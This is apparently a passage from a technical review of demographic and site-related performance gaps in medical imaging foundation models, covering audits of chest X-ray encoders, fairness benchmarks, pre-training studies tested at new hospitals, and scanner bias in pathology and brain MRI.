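The main test has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Even without the correction for multiple tests, a typical model's race gap in AUROC had to reach about 0.082 in Boston, or 0.065 at Stanford, to count as significant. To measure the test's power, Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test then detected a median gap of 0.042 in 25% of cases and one of 0.078 in 64%. Many of these models could therefore have AUROC gaps of 0.04 to 0.05 that the test missed, and gaps that large would matter to patients. The experiment does show that the false positive gaps are much larger than chance would produce, but this is not clear for the AUROC gaps.

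Every model in the experiment also uses frozen features, whereas Khan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder, which can make a large difference. For a masked-image encoder, they report that fine-tuning raised AUROC from 66.7 to 79.3 and reduced the sex gap from 2.59 points to 0.92. Because the random encoder is frozen too, the experiment does not show how the usual baseline, a network trained from scratch on the clinical task, would compare.

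*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained on top of the same frozen RAD-DINO encoder, using X-rays from Boston. For pneumonia, linear classifiers on the encoder's final summary of the image reached an AUROC of 0.791, while a larger module that also used details from several earlier layers reached 0.855. The larger module did better on all eight findings, but gaps in ranking performance between races, sexes and views widened for some findings and narrowed for others.

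Gupta and colleagues also varied which layers the module could use. Race was hardest to predict from the earliest layers, yet models that used only those layers had some of the largest ranking gaps. A strong racial signal in the features therefore did not imply a large ranking gap. They did not estimate the gap expected by chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

Lotfinia and colleagues also set only one threshold per model, although hospitals may choose other values, and they did not test separate thresholds for each group. They suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but their results do not show that this would help every group. In the earlier bedside-machine example, separate thresholds for each group did harm.

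The race results also come from two American hospitals, in Boston and Stanford. Two public encoders, RAD-DINO and a network trained on labelled X-rays, were pre-trained on images from these hospitals. Leaving out both encoders made little difference. None of the remaining 91 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, and 89 still had a significant gap in false positives. But the classifiers were also trained on images from these hospitals, so none of these tests measures the gaps at a hospital that contributed no training data.

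## Audits of released foundation models

Most hospitals will use an encoder released by a company or university rather than pre-train their own, and they need to know how classifiers built on it perform for different groups of patients. An audit measures this on the finished model. Auditors cannot vary the pre-training, so they can find a subgroup gap without learning what in the pre-training caused it. They also have to choose a baseline, a dataset and a measure, and audits of similar models have reached opposite conclusions.

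### Google's chest X-ray encoder

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined CXR Foundation, an encoder from Google. Google pre-trained it on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, using labels from the accompanying reports to teach it to distinguish normal from abnormal images. Google did not release the weights, so users could not fine-tune the encoder. They could send X-rays through an API and train a classifier on the fixed features it returned.

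Glocker and colleagues trained a linear classifier and two small neural networks, with three and five hidden layers, on these features from 76,205 CheXpert X-rays. The baseline was a DenseNet-121, a common image network, which was pre-trained on photographs and then had all its layers fine-tuned on the same X-rays. The researchers resampled the 38,240 test images so that the racial groups had equal size, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

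They first compared the features themselves, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which features vary most. Along each of the first three directions, they compared men with women and each pair of three racial groups, twelve comparisons in all. Ten showed a significant difference for Google's encoder and four for the baseline. All three comparisons between men and women were significant for Google's encoder, and none were for the baseline.

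The number of significant tests does not measure how far apart the groups are, and it depends on which directions come first. Disease labels shaped the whole baseline network, so disease probably dominates its leading directions, and a group signal could lie in a minor one. *Fairness and robustness of CLIP based models for chest X rays* (2025) reports a similar limitation in image-text models, where a classifier could recover patient attributes from the features although the principal components did not show them.

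The table lists the groups with the largest reported drops. The Youden index combines sensitivity and specificity, measured here at a threshold that gives a 20% false positive rate over all patients.

| Classifier | "No finding", women / men: AUROC | Youden index | Pleural effusion, Black / Asian patients: AUROC | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 baseline | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.59 |
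| Google features, linear | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.54 |
| Google features, three layers | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| Google features, five layers | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

With Google's features, the Youden index was 6.8% to 7.8% below the average over all groups for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% below it for Black patients on pleural effusion. The same calculation gives gaps of about 3% and 5% for the baseline.

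The gaps in AUROC changed much less. The sex gap for "no finding" was 0.02 for all four classifiers, and the race gap for effusion rose from 0.03 to 0.04 or 0.05. The baseline had a higher AUROC than the classifiers using Google's features for every group and all four findings tested.

The two drops also affect patients differently. For "no finding", sensitivity is the share of healthy patients whom the classifier clears. With Google's features, it cleared 73% to 76% of healthy women and 81% to 83% of healthy men, but it wrongly cleared about 20% of sick patients in each sex. The main effect on women would therefore be more unnecessary follow-up. For effusion, the classifiers missed more disease. Sensitivity fell from 72% with the baseline to 62% or 63% for Black patients, and by four or five points for White and Asian patients.

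The published confidence intervals are too narrow for the smallest groups, probably because the balanced test sets repeat images. Only 146 test X-rays showed pneumothorax in a Black patient. With so few cases, a standard formula gives a margin of about 0.04 either way for an AUROC of 0.87, compared with the published 0.01. The effusion result is more reliable because it is based on 897 X-rays of Black patients with effusion.

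Google's encoder differs from the baseline in its pre-training and in being frozen, and Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may explain part of the difference in results. They also suspect that the pre-training images, over 700,000 of which came from India, contributed. Outside researchers could not test either explanation by fine-tuning the encoder because they did not have its weights.

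### Other comparisons with supervised networks

A later audit of the same encoder found no such disadvantage. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, a conference abstract by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, used 243,331 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to compare a supervised network with classifiers on features from CXR Foundation, RAD-DINO and, as a control, the general-purpose encoder DINOv2. All reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 for "no finding". The study trained one version of each model on labels from the rule-based CheXpert program and another on labels that a large language model had extracted from the reports. The table shows the difference in false positive rate between Black and White patients.

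| Model | Race gap, rule-based labels | Race gap, language-model labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.071 | 0.054 | 24% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.085 | 0.068 | 19% |
| CXR Foundation | 0.066 | 0.054 | 18% |

The 95% interval for the supervised network's race gap is 0.055 to 0.088, which includes the gaps for both medical encoders. Pre-training on a very large X-ray collection therefore did not close the race gap or clearly widen it.

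Changing the labels narrowed the gap in every row. Sex gaps, which were only 0.015 to 0.020, fell by 26% on average, and gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 fell by 35% to 46%. Khosravi and colleagues think that the language model labelled more accurately and consistently. This would fit the mislabelling experiments, where errors concentrated in one group harmed that group. But it is unclear from the abstract which labels served as the reference in testing. If the test labels changed too, part of the reduction may reflect better measurement of errors rather than a fairer classifier.

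In *Embedding vs Image-Based AI*, Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view of frozen features. Classifiers trained on these features matched or outperformed networks trained directly on chest X-rays, were fairer, and needed far less computing power. In an earlier workshop paper, *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations* (2024), they suggested that weaker demographic signals in the features may explain the fairer results. Co-author Andrew Sellergren was also the lead author of Google's paper on CXR Foundation.

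### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

CheXzero did not learn from diagnostic labels, so in theory it should pick up fewer human labelling errors. Its developers trained CLIP further to match X-rays from Boston with their reports. To test for pneumonia, a user supplies the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model scores the X-ray by its similarity to each.

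Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero matched or outperformed the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But for all three findings, its rate of missed disease differed more than the radiologists' did between men and women, old and young patients, Black and White patients, and Black women and White men.

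The evidence for the race comparison is thin. If the 666 images have the same share of Black patients as the whole of CheXpert, about 36 show a Black patient, and fewer show one with a given finding. The published p-values, as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, presumably come from treating bootstrap resamples as separate observations. Other studies have found that radiologists' error rates also differ between patient groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues applied their test to published results for dermatologists, neither of the two AUROC gaps between patient groups was significant, but all four gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were.

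On the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly cleared sick patients more often if they were young, female or Black. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, as happens when one group's scores are shifted relative to another's. Yang, Liu and colleagues also added the patient's group to the sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

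They then tested 48 findings in PadChest, most of which a developer would not have trained a classifier for. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 of them and by more than 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults for 45. The largest gaps were in rare findings. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, meaning the model found every tube in one age group and none in the other, but only 163 images showed a tube, across all ages.

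A supervised DenseNet had nearly the same AUROC as CheXzero for "no finding" in Boston (0.84 compared with 0.85). CheXzero had smaller subgroup gaps for every attribute and task on the Boston test images, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the four other collections. An auditor's preferred model would therefore probably have depended on which collections they tested.

### Gaps that follow the dataset

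*FairMedFM*, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, covers 17 datasets and 20 released models, 11 that classify images and nine that outline structures. The AUROC gap between men and women averaged more than five points across the classification methods, and its direction depended mostly on the dataset. Most models had a higher AUROC for women in MIMIC-CXR and a Brazilian collection of retinal photographs, and for men in two other collections of eye images.

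This could mean that something in each dataset, such as the mix of disease stages or label quality, makes the task harder for one sex. It could also be chance, because all the models were tested on the same patients, and Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex gap in AUROC in MIMIC-CXR.

Jin and colleagues also tested standard methods for reducing bias, applying them to linear classifiers on frozen features and to LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to an otherwise fixed encoder. They averaged the results over chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images.

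| Method | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 75.51 | 76.04 | 0.53 |
| LoRA | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| LoRA, equal sampling of the groups | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |
| LoRA, extra weight on the group with the larger loss | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| LoRA, adversarial removal of sex from the features | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |

The adversarial method removed two thirds of the gap by lowering AUROC by 3.2 points for women and 0.6 for men. Weighting by loss also worsened performance for both sexes. Equal sampling improved performance for both and barely changed the gap. On frozen features, no method changed the gap by more than 0.07 points.

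The gaps in the table are also smaller than those in single datasets because each one compares women's and men's AUROC after averaging over the three collections. Men did better in the eye images and women in the chest X-rays, so the two gaps partly cancel out. A figure of 0.53 is thus compatible with gaps of several points in each collection.

Models that outline structures are scored by Dice, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. On skin lesions, the best unadapted general model had a Dice score of 83.6, with a gap of 1.7 points between the sexes. Fine-tuning raised the score to 90.9 and cut the gap to 0.1. Because the gap was already so small, one bias-reduction method brought little further improvement, and another lowered the score to 88.9 and widened the gap to 1.4. Results also tended to be more equal when the user drew a box around the lesion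 or marked five points than when they marked one.

The make-up of the pre-training data may also affect subgroup gaps. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports its developers' audit of a brain MRI encoder. Gaps in AUROC by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer were mostly small, and the main exceptions were between manufacturers on two common types of scan. The developers attribute these to Siemens scanners having supplied most of the pre-training images, but they did not rule out that patients scanned on different makes of machine also differed in how ill they were.

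### Why audit results differ

The two audits of Google's encoder contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. They overlap only on "no finding", where Glocker and colleagues also found the same race gap for the encoder as for the baseline, about 0.02 on the Youden index. The wider race gap they reported was for pleural effusion, for which Khosravi and colleagues give no result. Khosravi and colleagues also found a larger race gap in false positives for all their models, about 0.07 compared with 0.02 or less in the other audit. This is unsurprising, since they worked with a different hospital and did not report balancing the groups by age and prevalence.

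Fine-tuning an encoder instead of freezing it can widen or narrow a subgroup gap. In *FairMedFM*, switching from frozen features to LoRA raised AUROC by 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men, and nearly quadrupled the gap between them. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a masked-image encoder, the sex gap shrank to about a third of its size. A comparison between a frozen foundation model and a fully trained network therefore measures the combined effect of pre-training and freezing. Developers who can fine-tune an encoder learn little from such a comparison about the gap they will get.

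The choice of fairness measure affects the result most. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, the RAD-DINO classifier for pneumothorax gave false positives for 34% of X-rays of Asian patients and 11% of X-rays of Hispanic or Latino patients, but the race gap in AUROC was 0.041 and not significant. These figures pool several hospitals, which may explain part of the gap in false positives. On skin and retinal images, none of the 56 AUROC gaps was significant, but the median gap in false-positive rate between age groups was 32 points for skin and 42 for the retina. *OphMAE* (2026) compares a new eye-imaging encoder with the older RETFound and reports the same pattern. AUROC was similar across sexes and racial groups, but sensitivity and the reliability of positive and negative results often varied. Neither encoder was fairer on every disease and measure.

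Small subgroups also limit what an audit can conclude. The retinal test set had only 422 Black and 244 Asian patients, so a race gap in AUROC smaller than about 0.077 would not have been statistically significant.

### Does encoding a patient group cause a gap?

Many audits test whether a model's features reveal patients' demographics, and the features usually do. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* reports that models could predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance from the features of CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image-text encoder. Yang, Liu and colleagues used CheXzero's features to predict whether a patient was Black, with an AUROC of 0.78 on 480 Boston X-rays with equal numbers from each group. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience did barely better than chance at identifying race.

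A model's features can encode race without medical pre-training. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fitted linear classifiers to frozen features of CheXpert images and predicted race with an AUROC of 0.78 from RAD-DINO and 0.76 from DINOv2, which was pre-trained on general images.

An encoder's features can reveal a patient's group without the classifier using that information. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for linear classifiers. Suppose an encoder produces two features, one that reflects the disease and one whose mean is 3 standard deviations higher in group B than in group A. The second feature alone distinguishes the groups with an AUROC of 0.98. If the classifier gives it a weight of 0, the scores do not depend on it. If the weight is 0.2,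 scores in group B rise by 0.6 on average. With the normally distributed scores and threshold of 0.84 used before, the false positive rate is then about 20% in group A and 41% in group B, and sensitivity is 80% in group A and 92% in group B. The encoding therefore affects the scores only if the classifier uses it, and in this simple case it creates a threshold gap but no ranking gap.

Some evidence suggests that real classifiers use group information. Among the 3,456 chest X-ray networks from Boston, those that encoded more of it tended to have larger threshold gaps. This is only a correlation, so Askari and Golnari removed the information, using a formula that changes the features as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering sex, race or age. They trained small networks on the original and the altered features and compared how often each classified sick patients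 as healthy.

Removing age information from BiomedCLIP's features reduced the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The classifiers' AUROC fell by 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. A nonlinear network could still predict age from the altered features, with an AUROC of 0.56 for BiomedCLIP and 0.69 for RAD-DINO. The gap fell more with BiomedCLIP, which retained less age information, as expected if the classifiers had been using age. The results for race are weaker. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the interval for that change includes zero, and with RAD-DINO it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. All the intervals come from three runs with the same 15,000 patients.

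How strongly a model encoded race was a poor guide for ranking gaps. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, models built on the earliest layers encoded race least but still had some of the largest gaps. The study also measured how well the features in three kinds of classifier on RAD-DINO identified Black patients. The AUROC was 0.893 for the encoder's own summary of the image, 0.809 for a hidden layer trained to detect diseases, and 0.946 for a larger module that also drew on earlier layers. The hidden layer had less extreme race gaps than the raw summary, which fits the idea that encoding race causes gaps. But the larger module encoded race most strongly and also avoided the most extreme gaps, although its race gaps for pneumonia grew.

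The contrast between encoding and subgroup gaps is clearest for X-ray view. All three approaches identified the view almost perfectly, so its encoding hardly changed, but the gaps between views tended to shrink as the classifiers became more complex, possibly because they made better use of the disease signal.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that it is not in itself unfair for a model to encode a patient's group, and that developers should not try to remove this information completely. One reason is that accurate diagnoses reveal information about group membership when disease rates differ between groups. Suppose each of 14 independent findings affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Someone who knew only which findings a patient had could guess the group correctly 84% of the time by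 choosing group B whenever there were three or more. A perfect diagnostic model would therefore encode the group even if it used no other sign of it.

They also argue that forcing the features to match can require treating similar patients differently. Suppose 80% of sick patients in group A have mild disease and 20% have severe disease, and the proportions are reversed in group B. To give both groups the same features, the encoder must represent three quarters of A's mild cases as severe, or three quarters of B's severe cases as mild, or something in between. Two patients with equally severe disease would then receive different scores because of their group. The match would also hold only for the dataset the developers used to achieve it.

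Another proposal is to require that a prediction stay the same if only the patient's sex were different. Petersen and colleagues question what changing only sex would mean, since sex affects torso shape, organ size, breast tissue and how some diseases appear, and somebody would have to decide which of these to hold fixed. They add that encoding demographic information can even help, because a model that learns the relevant anatomy on a continuous scale may serve people of mixed ancestry better than one that relies on categories such as "Black" and "White".

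Their objections apply mainly to strict invariance, and they accept that milder penalties on group information may be useful. Askari and Golnari removed only part of that information, which lowered AUROC only slightly, so their result does not contradict these objections. It is less clear whether the removal made the classifier fairer. Young patients are probably healthy more often, and a well-calibrated model will then give them higher scores for "no finding" and wrongly clear a larger share of those who are sick. Removing age from the features lowers that share but may make the scores less well calibrated, as Parikh and colleagues found when they matched features between the sexes. Askari and Golnari report error rates and AUROC but not calibration. If young patients at a new hospital are as healthy as those in the training data, a separate threshold for them could reduce the same errors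 without discarding useful information. If they are sicker, for instance because doctors there order X-rays only for serious symptoms, the link the classifier learned between youth and health would be misleading, and removing it could help.

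## Pre-trained models tested at hospitals and on scanners they had not seen

A hospital that adopts a pre-trained model needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients and how much that accuracy will differ between subgroups. Most studies that test models at new sites find that pre-training improves overall accuracy there, but few measure the subgroup gap. Some seemingly external tests use a hospital whose images were already in the encoder's pre-training set.

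### More photographs

Google ran some of the earliest large tests. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) used networks of 24 to 380 million parameters, pre-trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet (1.3 million), a larger version of ImageNet (14 million) or JFT, a Google collection of 300 million with noisy labels. The study included no network trained from scratch. Its baseline was a common 50-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet, so it compares more pre-training with less.

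Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned each network on a medical task and then tested it, without further adjustment, on data from elsewhere. Networks trained on CheXpert were tested on NIH X-rays, those trained on British mammograms on mammograms from a Chicago hospital, and those trained on American skin photographs on cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives AUROC × 100 for the X-rays and mammograms, and the percentage of skin cases in which the model's top choice was right.

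| Task | Baseline, original site | Baseline, new site | Largest network with ImageNet, new site | Largest network with JFT, original site | Largest network with JFT, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 58.7 | 22.3 | 27.7 | 64.0 | 28.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 76.2 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 76.9 |
| Mammograms | 85.9 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 87.1 | 74.5 |

The largest network with JFT pre-training beat the baseline at every new site, but its size and design account for much of the gain. On the skin photographs it gained 6.3 points, while the same network with only ImageNet pre-training gained 5.4. Pre-training on JFT's 300 million photographs instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million added 0.9 points for skin, 1.3 for chest X-rays and 0.6 for mammograms.

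More pre-training also did little to reduce the loss of accuracy at new sites. The larger networks did better there mainly because they were already more accurate on the original data. On skin photographs, the baseline lost 36.4 points between the original and the new data, and the largest network lost 35.4. On mammograms, they lost 12.9 and 12.6 points. The mammogram comparison is rougher because the networks that produced the original-site figures had also trained on some American images, and the team retrained them on British images alone for the Chicago test.

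Accuracy at the original site was not a reliable basis for choosing a network. Google's smallest network with ImageNet pre-training scored 76.5 on CheXpert, compared with 76.2 for the baseline, but 72.8 on the NIH images, compared with 75.0 for the baseline.

Mustafa and colleagues also measured how far the worst-served group fell below the average. They grouped patients by skin tone for skin photographs, breast density for mammograms, and age or sex for chest X-rays. The gap did not vary consistently with network size or the amount of pre-training. Most groups did better than with the baseline, though some improved more than others. The exception was one category of breast density, for which the largest network did worse, though JFT pre-training made up some of that loss.

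They conclude that pre-training on photographs did not worsen bias in the groups they examined, but they describe these measurements only for the original test sets. Their results therefore support the claim that pre-training improved accuracy at new hospitals and left gaps roughly unchanged at the original ones. They did not compare racial groups or measure threshold gaps.

### Adding unlabelled medical images

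A year later, a larger Google team introduced REMEDIS in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022). REMEDIS takes a network pre-trained on JFT photographs, adds a second stage of contrastive pre-training on unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tunes the network on labelled ones. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published a later version in 2023.

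The table compares REMEDIS with models fine-tuned directly after pre-training on ImageNet or JFT. All figures come from the new data. They are AUROC, except for skin conditions, where they are the share of cases with the right answer among the top three. The last column shows REMEDIS after retraining with all the available labels from the new site.

| Task | Original data | New data | ImageNet | JFT | REMEDIS | REMEDIS, retrained |
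|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | United States | Australia | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.864 |
| Swelling of the central retina | Thailand | Australia | 0.685 | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Chest X-ray findings | CheXpert | NIH | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer patients | Bowel cancer patients in Graz, Austria | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.958 |
| Survival with bowel cancer | Graz, 1984–2007 | Graz, 2008–2013 | 0.649 | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.798 |
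| Breast cancer within 39 months | United Kingdom | United States | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

REMEDIS had the best result on the new data in every task, although the data for the survival task came from a later period at the same institution, not from a new hospital. The gain was largest for lymph nodes, possibly because the team had pre-trained the network for that task on 50 million image patches covering 32 types of cancer, which probably included a wide range of tissue and staining.

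In four of the six tasks, REMEDIS and the network with JFT pre-training alone lost the same amount of accuracy at the new site, to within 0.005. In the other two, REMEDIS reduced the loss from 0.125 to 0.078 for lymph nodes and from 0.158 to 0.145 for mammograms. Labels from the new site usually helped more than the extra medical pre-training. For chest X-rays, the pre-training added 0.013 to the AUROC and retraining on local labels added another 0.037. The practical benefit of REMEDIS was that it matched the supervised networks with 1% to 33% of the local labeled data they had used.

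In an appendix, Azizi and colleagues compare groups by age and sex for skin conditions and by age and breast density for mammograms, with patient counts for each group in both the original and the new data. They report that accuracy was more even across groups with REMEDIS and improved for every group except a couple of density categories. They chart the results but do not calculate the gaps between groups or test whether they could be due to chance. The new mammography data included only 71 women in the densest category, and fewer would have had cancer. The team describes the analysis as exploratory and calls for more rigorous work.

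A rough calculation suggests that REMEDIS could have closed only part of the age gap in skin conditions. The American skin model that Schrouff and colleagues tested in Australia and New Zealand had an age gap of about 21 points there. On the Australian data, REMEDIS was 2.5 points more accurate than the network with ImageNet pre-training, and patients over 65 made up 48% of the test cases. If the whole gain had gone to them and no other group had changed, their accuracy would have risen by 5.2 points, narrowing a 21-point gap to about 16.

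Both studies are early results from Google, which developed the networks. JFT is not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the main comparisons exactly. Google has released the networks pre-trained on 14 million photographs, and Mustafa and colleagues found that these did nearly as well as the JFT versions on most tasks.

### An eye encoder in Brazil

*Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2024) compares subgroup gaps with and without pre-training more directly. The study fine-tuned RETFound, an encoder for photographs of the retina, to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in a Brazilian dataset. RETFound's pre-training images included none from South America. The baseline was a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same data.

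Balancing sick and healthy cases left the team with 1,416 images. It used 60% for training and 30% for testing, then repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the training images. The table shows the gaps in AUROC points (one point is 0.01), and a dash marks a figure not given in the study.

| Training images used | AUROC, RETFound | AUROC, from scratch | Sex gap, RETFound | Sex gap, from scratch | Age gap, RETFound | Age gap, from scratch |
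|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.653 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.631 | 0.6 | – | 16.4 | 34.2 |
| 50% | 0.813 | 0.628 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 13.9 | – |
| 25% | 0.689 | 0.607 | 0.03 | – | 24.0 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.536 | 0.567 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

With all the training data, RETFound had smaller gaps than the baseline for both sex and age. Its AUROC for the worst-served age group was 0.85, while the baseline's worst group never exceeded 0.60. But the baseline was weak, since a very large network cannot learn much from about 850 images. Most developers would have started from ImageNet weights instead, which the study does not test.

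RETFound's age gap tripled when the training data was cut to a quarter, while its sex gap almost vanished. Results from the smallest samples are hard to interpret because both models were close to guessing with 10% of the data, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. Queiroz and colleagues also note that random sampling can leave very few or no patients from a small age group.

Chance could explain much of the variation in the age gap. The test set had about 425 images, and patients aged 51 to 75 made up about 57% of the dataset, which leaves about 180 test images for the other three age groups combined. For a group with 30 sick and 30 healthy patients and an AUROC of 0.85, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The age gap of 7.5 points with the full data could therefore be entirely due to chance, and the rise to 24 points is uncertain.

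The encoder had not been trained on the Brazilian patients, but the classifier was trained on other patients from the same dataset. The experiment therefore suggests what a clinic could expect if it fine-tuned RETFound on its own labelled images. It does not show how well a model fine-tuned elsewhere would work at that clinic.

### Scanner makers in brain MRI

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* describes Neuro-JEPA, a brain MRI encoder pre-trained on 1.55 million scans of 282,693 patients at the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. In June 2026, its developers reported gaps in AUROC for detecting cancer, hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid), swelling and dementia. They trained small classifiers on the encoder's output and tested them on NYU patients whose scans they had left out of pre-training.

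The gaps between scanner makers described above appeared on T2-weighted and FLAIR scans, two types of MRI that are sensitive to fluid. The developers link the gaps to the pre-training data, which came mostly from Siemens machines. However, the classifiers were trained on labelled images from the same hospitals, presumably with a similar mix of machines, so the imbalance could have caused the gaps at that stage instead. Retraining the classifiers on equal numbers of scans from each maker, with the encoder unchanged, would help separate the two explanations.

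The developers attribute the gaps to realistic differences in the data rather than a systematic failure of the model. Whatever the cause, the gaps affect patients at hospitals with less common scanners. The other makes were probably rare in the pre-training data rather than absent, so the result does not measure performance on unseen scanners. Theory suggests that pre-training should help most with a new scanner, provided the pre-training images varied in similar ways.

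Pre-training on medical images did not always improve accuracy in brain MRI. Neuro-JEPA's developers compared encoders on 41 combinations of public dataset, task and scan type, training the classifiers on each dataset. A fairly small network trained from scratch had a mean AUROC of 0.748. Only Neuro-JEPA did better, at 0.785, while three other released encoders scored between 0.721 and 0.741.

### Pathology slides from different scanners and centres

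Researchers can rarely scan the same patient on several MRI machines, but they can scan the same glass slide on several scanners. Because the tissue is identical, any change in a model's output reflects acquisition shift alone.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) tested released pathology encoders on images from several scanners and found that scanner bias persisted. The paper reduced this bias by adding a contrastive penalty when fine-tuning for a specific task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead adjusts the encoder after pre-training, using slides matched across scanners and stains.

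When the same slides are scanned on every scanner, an encoder can learn to ignore the scanner without losing information about the disease. This is because the scanner does not change the tissue, and every diagnosis appears on every scanner. Hiding a patient's sex or age from a model, by contrast, can make its predictions worse.

Slides from different medical centres differ in the scanner used and in other ways, such as how the laboratory stains them. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders and found that the features of all ten strongly reflected the medical centre. The features predicted the centre more accurately than they predicted the cancer type or the organ the tissue came from.

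They also introduced a robustness index, which is above 1 when biological features outweigh the centre's signature. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above 1, and for all but one, a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. The centre signal also affected the cancer-type classifiers, whose misclassifications traced back to images of other cancers from the same centre.

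*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which none of 20 encoders was fully robust to differences between centres. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). This could be an effect of the amount of data, but larger collections may also come from more centres. Kömen and colleagues then standardised the stain colours and corrected the features for differences between centres, but even together these steps did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres.

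A model that relies on features of the centre can be less accurate for some patient groups. For example, one centre might supply most of the Black patients in a training set and, because of how doctors refer patients, mostly slides of one type of lung cancer. A classifier that recognised the centre's stain would be more likely to predict that type for any slide from the centre. It would then misdiagnose Black patients there who had the other type more often than White patients at other centres, even though it used no information about race.

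Vaidya and colleagues (2024) measured race gaps in *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, which includes tests on independent cohorts. With common methods, the difference in AUROC between White and Black patients was 3.0 points for distinguishing types of breast cancer, 10.9 for types of lung cancer and 16.0 for predicting a mutation in brain tumours. Encoders with self-supervised pre-training narrowed these gaps but did not eliminate them. They also did better than weaker encoders combined with methods for correcting bias. This is some of the best evidence that pre-training can narrow an AUROC gap between racial groups outside the training data. The benefit may be smaller for chest X-rays, where the usual baseline is already strong, than for pathology, where the older encoders were weak.

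### Why few tests measure the gap at a new hospital

The tests by Google, Queiroz and colleagues, and the Neuro-JEPA team differ in whether the encoder, the classifier or both had been trained on data from the test hospitals.

| Test | New to the encoder? | New to the classifier? | Groups compared at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, all three tasks | Yes | Yes | None described |
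| REMEDIS, skin and mammography | Yes | Yes | Age, sex or breast density, in charts |
| REMEDIS, chest X-rays | Yes | Yes | None |
| RETFound in Brazil | Yes | No | Age and sex |
| Neuro-JEPA, scanner makers at NYU | No | No | Age, sex, race and scanner maker |
| Neuro-JEPA, trained at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested at NYU | No | Yes | None |

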